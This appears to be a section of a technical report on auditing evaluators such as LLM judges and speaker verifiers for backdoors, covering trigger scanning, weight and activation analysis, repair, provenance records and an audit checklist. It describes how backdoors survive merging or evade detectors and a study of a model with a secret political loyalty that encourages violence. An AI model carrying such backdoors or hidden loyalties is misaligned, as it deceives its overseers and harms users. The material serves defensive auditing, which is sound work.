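A tester who has the evaluator's weights can search them for a hidden rule, or try to remove the rule without finding it. A tester who has the training records can also check where the evaluator came from. Researchers have developed most of these methods for language models, so the methods suit LLM judges and safety classifiers better than speaker verifiers.

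### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction works backwards from a model to the input that activates its backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that exploits the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise their poisoned training examples.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples. The scanner collects the strings that recur, puts each one in front of ordinary prompts, and looks for three signs of a trigger:

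- The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output is very different from what the model writes without the string.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produces insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would do the same about 5% of the time.

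Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. That is a problem for LLM judges. The judges in BadJudge wrote feedback before each score, so only the final score was the same across poisoned outputs. Tong and colleagues point out that older methods, which go through every possible output, can't handle a model that writes free text.

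An auditor who ignores the feedback and searches only for text that gets the top score may not find a planted trigger, because many strings that nobody planted can also fool a model. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that use a model's gradients to build a string that causes the unwanted behaviour. The methods found general-purpose jailbreak strings but never the planted trigger.

A simpler search did better. It inserted about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens, plus the real trigger, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, a real auditor would not know which trigger to include, and a two-token trigger would mean searching 576 million ordered pairs from the same pool.

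A backdoor can only bias a score if the trigger is in the material the evaluator judged, so an auditor can search that material for it. The auditor can list words and phrases that are much more common in one system's replies than in the others', insert each into poor replies from another system, and see whether the scores jump. In BadJudge, the saboteur's chatbot put the same trigger in every reply, so this test would probably have exposed the rare-word trigger. Nobody appears to have tried it on a judge.

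The auditor should leave the question and scoring instructions unchanged during this test. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes backdoors that need two triggers, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. A judge's backdoor could similarly need one phrase in the instructions and another in the reply.

Triggers based on meaning or style are harder to reconstruct. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation approach on a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows what the backdoor does and wants to find the situation that activates it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic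 settings.

### Reading the weights

All these searches involve running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger in the weights alone. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base checkpoint from those of the fine-tuned model, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary.

The raw measurements are almost useless because any fine-tuning of the same base model changes similar things. Two unrelated clean models rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's measurement in the suspect model with its average across a few clean fine-tuned models, and looks for tokens whose measurements are unusually high in the suspect. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

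The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. But a saboteur who knew about the method could defeat it. When Khilar added the detection measure as a penalty during poisoning, the method missed the trigger at every penalty strength tested, while the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed the same.

Larger models are also harder to inspect this way. Khilar cites a detector of poisoned add-ons whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, also concluded that weight analysis works much worse on large, complex models than on small ones.

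The method would need a different starting point for a speaker verifier, because audio has no fixed vocabulary to rank. It would also need a base model that can be trusted. Comparing the VoicePrivacy organisers' 2026 checkpoint with Microsoft's original WavLM might reveal tampering by the organisers, but not tampering at Microsoft.

### Watching the model as it works

Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found activation patterns shared by many different backdoors in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Suppressing these patterns made the backdoors less effective, and amplifying them caused the unwanted behaviour without a trigger.

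An auditor might be able to detect a backdoor's trigger reliably and still have no way to turn the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that make a model switch from English to French or German. Some activation features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a method that flags triggered inputs without relying on activation patterns. The method had an AUC of 0.987 to 0.992 on an 8-billion-parameter model and perfect detection on a model designed to evade activation-based detectors.

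Methods that flag inputs are usually little help before a model's release, because the auditor has no triggered inputs to give them. After an evaluation, the tester can run a detector over all the stored replies, which include triggered ones if a backdoor changed the score. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have tested the newer detectors on a backdoored judge.

Tong and colleagues tried three older detectors on their judges, with poor results. The ranges cover the three types of trigger.

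| Detector | What it looks for | Triggered replies flagged | Clean replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Words that make the text less natural | 79% to 94% | 81% to 83% |
| BKI | Words that abruptly change the judge's internal state | 0% to 53% | 20% |
| Inconsistency check | Scores that contradict the written feedback | 26% to 66% | 78% |

The inconsistency check flagged clean replies more often than triggered ones, whatever the trigger. The poisoned judges had apparently learned to write feedback that matched the false scores.

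*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for long stretches of output that a model produces with abnormally high confidence, which can happen when a backdoor makes it recite a fixed text. A backdoor in a judge might fix only a single digit at the end of the output, which is probably too short for this method to detect.

### How researchers test these tools

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading security and AI conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder set of photographs. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it, and only nine papers reported how well the attacks were hidden.

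Abad and colleagues then ran over 3,000 experiments of their own. Several defences did well on the tiny images, but only one worked on ImageNet-1K, where it stopped nearly all attacks and kept the model's accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%. The others either left the backdoor working or severely reduced the model's accuracy.

Most of these defences were designed for image classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about any particular tool for judge models. They are still a good reason to distrust a detection rate measured on a few small models, especially if the saboteur in the test knew nothing about the detector.

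### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable, at least in theory. Its two main results differ in how much access the auditor has.

In the black-box result, the auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The saboteur can add a backdoor to any classifier that no efficient auditor can detect, where "efficient" means that computing time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security.

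A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether the fine details of each input contain a valid signature and changes its answer if they do. An auditor without the key has almost no chance of producing such an input, however many inputs they try. An auditor with the weights might still find the backdoor by noticing the part of the model that checks signatures.

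In the white-box result, the auditor has both the weights and the training data. The proof covers only certain simple methods that pass the input through randomly chosen functions and train a model on the results. The saboteur follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. These numbers look random to any efficient auditor if certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

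Khilar describes later proofs that extend white-box undetectability to pretrained image networks. For one class of networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't find the backdoor. None of the results Khilar describes deals specifically with LLM judges or speaker verifiers, so the proofs don't show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in those models, but that is no reason to assume they are safer.

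These white-box proofs also assume that the saboteur constructs the weights. A saboteur who can only poison the data depends on ordinary training to learn the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), as Khilar summarises it, argues that poisoning therefore can't plant a trigger that is too hard to learn, and that someone with the weights can in principle reconstruct any trigger that training can learn. Current tools may still fail to do so.

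The supplier of a checkpoint could therefore hide a backdoor much better than someone who contributes training examples. An inspection that finds no backdoor should do little to reassure a team that doesn't trust its supplier.

### Auditing for a hidden loyalty

A saboteur might give a model a general loyalty to someone instead of a fixed trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the Qwen-2.5 chatbot to favour one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They did this in about 70% of the relevant test conversations and almost never in others.

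The researchers then questioned the models in five ways, such as asking directly about hidden loyalties or writing the beginning of a confession for the model to continue. When the auditor did not know the beneficiary, none of these methods detected the loyalty in any model, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation would activate it. When the auditor knew the beneficiary, detection rates for the three main models were between 0% and 17%, based on only 30 attempts per combination of method and model. An automated auditing agent called Petri could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones unless it was given both the beneficiary and the activating conditions.

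Monitoring the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, randomly sampled 100 conversations from each mixture, and had another language model rate how concerning each one was.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations with the highest concern rating | How many of those were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
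| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Such samples would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations on average, so the monitor probably gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them. That may be enough, since a single confirmed case would justify an investigation. But these counts are very small, and the poisoned conversations were easy to detect because they openly encouraged extreme acts.

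Poisoned data for a judge would look much more ordinary. A bad answer with full marks could come from a careless annotator. A team could have an unrelated model re-mark the training examples, then read those whose scores differ most. This should expose the false marks in BadJudge's partial-access and full-access attacks, but not the minimal-access attack, which did not falsify any marks.

A hidden loyalty is easier to investigate in an evaluation because the likely beneficiaries are the developers of the systems under test, which gives the auditor a short list of suspects. The auditor should test all of them in the same way, because a model can also show some loyal behaviour towards people other than its real beneficiary. When Lamerton and Roger gave the auditor full information, their model showed loyal behaviour towards the real beneficiary in 18% of attempts and towards four other politicians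 in 4% to 8%.

### Repairing a judge

In 2025, Goldwasser and three co-authors published methods for removing backdoors without finding them first, though these only apply under assumptions about the task. Tong and colleagues tried three repairs on their poisoned judges. The table shows the results for the rare-word trigger when the saboteur had full access.

| Judge | Share of top scores | Average score | Clean accuracy |
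|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 0% | 1.51 | 42.5% |
| After poisoning | 93.8% | 4.90 | 45.0% |
| Repaired with five worked examples in the prompt | 75.0% | 4.65 | 25.0% |
| Repaired with continued fine-tuning on clean data | 6.3% | 2.79 | 35.0% |
| Repaired by merging with another judge | 0% | 1.62 | 53.8% |

After continued fine-tuning, the average score was still 1.28 points above its original level, so the saboteur kept more than a third of the benefit. The share of top scores therefore overstates how well this repair worked. Merging returned the average almost to its original level.

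The same repairs were much less effective on judges that compare two answers. Merging lowered the win rate of the saboteur's chatbot from 95% to only 58.8%, and the merged judge's clean accuracy was 56%, not far above guessing. The abstract's claim that merging cuts the attack's success to nearly zero therefore holds only for judges that score one answer at a time.

Worked examples raised these judges' clean accuracy from 54% to 85%, higher than before the poisoning, but the saboteur's chatbot still won 93.8% of comparisons. A team that checked only clean accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

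### When merging fails

Merging means averaging the weights of two models. It can weaken a backdoor that only one of them has. Suppose both start from a base checkpoint with weights w, and honest fine-tuning adds a to one model and b to the other. If a saboteur adds a change δ to the first model, the merged weights are

w + (a + b)/2 + δ/2

Half of the saboteur's change is left, which may be too little to activate the backdoor. But if the saboteur tampered with the base checkpoint, both models contain all of δ, and the merged weights are

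w + (a + b)/2 + δ

Averaging models' weights does not remove a change δ that they all inherited from a shared ancestor. This assumes that δ survived fine-tuning and that adding weights has simple effects on behaviour, which is only roughly true. Averaged models usually share an ancestor, because averaging generally works only for models fine-tuned from the same base.

BadJudge merged two models that had been poisoned separately. One scored single answers and the other compared pairs, and both came from a public base model that the researchers had not altered. Merging apparently weakened each model's backdoor. Nobody appears to have tested merging on judges that inherited the same backdoor from their base. The five voice evaluators in the 2026 challenge would have this problem too.

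Other evidence suggests caution about repairs. As explained earlier, a saboteur can design a backdoor to survive clean fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research in which safety training failed to remove backdoors and training against adversarial inputs made them harder to detect.

Hughes and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by pruning, which means deleting parts of a model. Deleting half of the attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, cut the success rate of a backdoor against safeguards from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Heavy pruning raised the success rate of a different backdoor, which made replies hostile, from 46% to between 61% and 81%, although by then the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test.

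Finding a backdoor's traces may not help to remove it. Khilar restored the original value of every weight the detection method had examined, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

### Retraining from a trusted start

An evaluator is easier to replace than most AI systems, because nobody needs it to run continuously. If the tester has kept the outputs of the mechanism under test, a new evaluator can rescore them.

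Many judges take little compute to retrain. Tong and colleagues trained each of theirs in about five hours on four GPUs. But retraining on the same poisoned examples would plant the same backdoor, and starting from the same tampered checkpoint could preserve it. A team that doesn't know where the problem started should change the base checkpoint and recheck the data.

A trusted starting model is harder to find for a speaker verifier. Few teams could repeat WavLM's pretraining. The rest can start from another developer's model or train a smaller verifier from scratch, though a smaller one might overestimate privacy.

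A team that doesn't know the trigger can't check directly whether a repair has removed the backdoor. It can't directly rule out a backdoor in a replacement either, but an independent model is unlikely to contain the same one. For a published result, replacing a suspect evaluator is therefore usually safer than repairing it.

### Records of where an evaluator came from

The easiest way to trace a model is with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. If the organisers of a challenge publish the hash of their base checkpoint, entrants can confirm that they downloaded the right file. Publishing hashes of the training data, scripts and test outputs lets outsiders detect later changes to them.

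A signed training record links an evaluator's final weights to the data, code and settings used to produce them. The trainer lists the hashes of all these files and digitally signs the list. If someone later finds a problem in a dataset, investigators can use these records to find the evaluators trained on it. The signature identifies who made the record, but a dishonest trainer can sign a false one.

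Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend auditable records of which data went into a model and where it came from, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. They also recommend auditing both the data and the finished model, because each of these measures can fail. They consider all of these defences underdeveloped, and they wrote for governments and the developers of the most advanced AI.

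Their report describes a real case of poisoning. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and the developers of the chatbot DeepSeek R1 used it in training. Users could then exploit the text to get around the model's safeguards. Records of the training data would not have prevented this, since the data did come from those repositories, but they could have helped the developers trace the cause.

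### Rerunning the work

An outside auditor can check a training record by repeating the training. This would expose a trainer who claimed to use clean data but released weights from a different run. The new weights may not match the released ones exactly, because different chips can round numbers differently, so the auditor may have to compare the two evaluators' scores and accept small differences.

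A full rerun isn't always necessary. If the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, the auditor can pick some intervals at random and repeat only those. Suppose the auditor repeats each interval with probability p, and the saboteur tampered with k of them. The chance of missing all the tampering is

(1 − p)^k

With p = 10%, the auditor has a 12% chance of missing the tampering if it affects 20 intervals, and a 0.5% chance if it affects 50. A saboteur who needs to tamper with only one interval would escape detection 90% of the time.

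Rerunning a submitted voice evaluation repeats any error caused by unsuitable training speech. If the organisers had the anonymiser, they could produce new training speech and compare the results. An entrant who wants to keep the software secret could instead let the organisers send recordings to it over the internet, but might then process those recordings differently.

The auditor should also control the random numbers. In Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box result, the saboteur uses the right data and algorithm, so rerunning the training with the saboteur's random numbers would reproduce the backdoor. The organisers can reduce this risk by choosing the random seed after everyone has committed to the data and code.

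### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

Sometimes the owner of an evaluator won't release its weights, perhaps because entrants could use them to cheat. Trusted hardware lets outsiders check which model ran without seeing the weights. The chip runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement containing the hashes of the code and weights. NVIDIA's H100 chips can do this, and in 2024 benchmarks the protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 10%. Outsiders still have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way into the protected area.

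A zero-knowledge proof does not rely on the chip. It shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about the private inputs. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them, then proves that those weights produced each verdict.

The drawback is that the proofs are slow to generate. zkLLM, a system that Haochen Sun and colleagues published in 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 1,000 verdicts one after another could take about ten days.

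Proving that someone trained a model correctly takes even more computation. Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published the same year, took 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, the 6,500 steps of fine-tuning estimated earlier for the voice evaluator would take 68 days, and WavLM-large alone is about 30 times bigger than that network. Newer systems may be faster, but for most small teams, letting an outsider rerun the training would take much less computation.

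None of these methods shows that the evaluator's scores can be trusted. A backdoored judge has a valid hash, and trusted hardware can correctly confirm that it gave the saboteur's chatbot five out of five. A proof of training can show that the judge came from a particular dataset, but the proof is just as valid if 1,000 of the examples have false scores. Tracing can prevent someone from secretly swapping the model or data, and it identifies the files that auditors still have to examine.

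### An audit procedure for a small team

The steps below begin with precautions that take little effort. The last three matter most when an earlier step has revealed a problem or when a lot depends on the result. No one has tested the whole sequence, and several steps rest on inferences made in this section and the previous one.

1. **Record the origins.** Before seeing any results, list who supplied the base checkpoint, training data, labels and scoring instructions, and save a hash of every file. This makes later changes detectable and shows which evaluators share an ancestor.

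2. **Keep the outputs and raw scores.** Store every reply or anonymised recording, along with the evaluator's score for each reply or pair. The team can then replace a suspect evaluator without running the mechanism under test again.

3. **Check the fine-tuning data.** Have an unrelated model re-mark the examples, then read the largest disagreements and a random sample of the rest. For voice data, listen to some recordings and confirm that the same anonymiser produced the training and test speech. This can catch crude poisoning and honest mistakes, but not a backdoor in the base checkpoint.

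4. **Test the evaluator's behaviour.** For a judge, have people label about 100 replies from each system, and insert some known unsafe passages. For a speaker verifier, use a deliberately weakened version of the anonymiser. These checks measure the error that matters, whatever caused it, so a team with very little time should do them first.

5. **Use a second evaluator.** Choose one with a different base checkpoint and different training data. For voice, report the lowest equal error rate. For a chatbot, have people read the replies on which the judges disagree, and some on which they agree. A saboteur would then have to compromise both evaluators or find an error that people miss.

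6. **Look for the trigger.** If one system does suspiciously well, search its outputs for unusual words or sounds and try them on other systems' outputs. Run a scanner if the weights are available. Finding a trigger would be strong evidence of a backdoor, while finding nothing would prove little.

7. **Replace a suspect evaluator.** Start from a different base checkpoint, use data that has passed step 3, and score the stored outputs again. The difference between the old and new scores shows how much the result depended on the evaluator.

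8. **Ask an outsider to repeat the evaluation.** Give them the files, hashes and scripts, and let them choose the random seed and, if possible, run the anonymiser or chatbot themselves. This protects the result against the team's own mistakes and against its interest in a good score.
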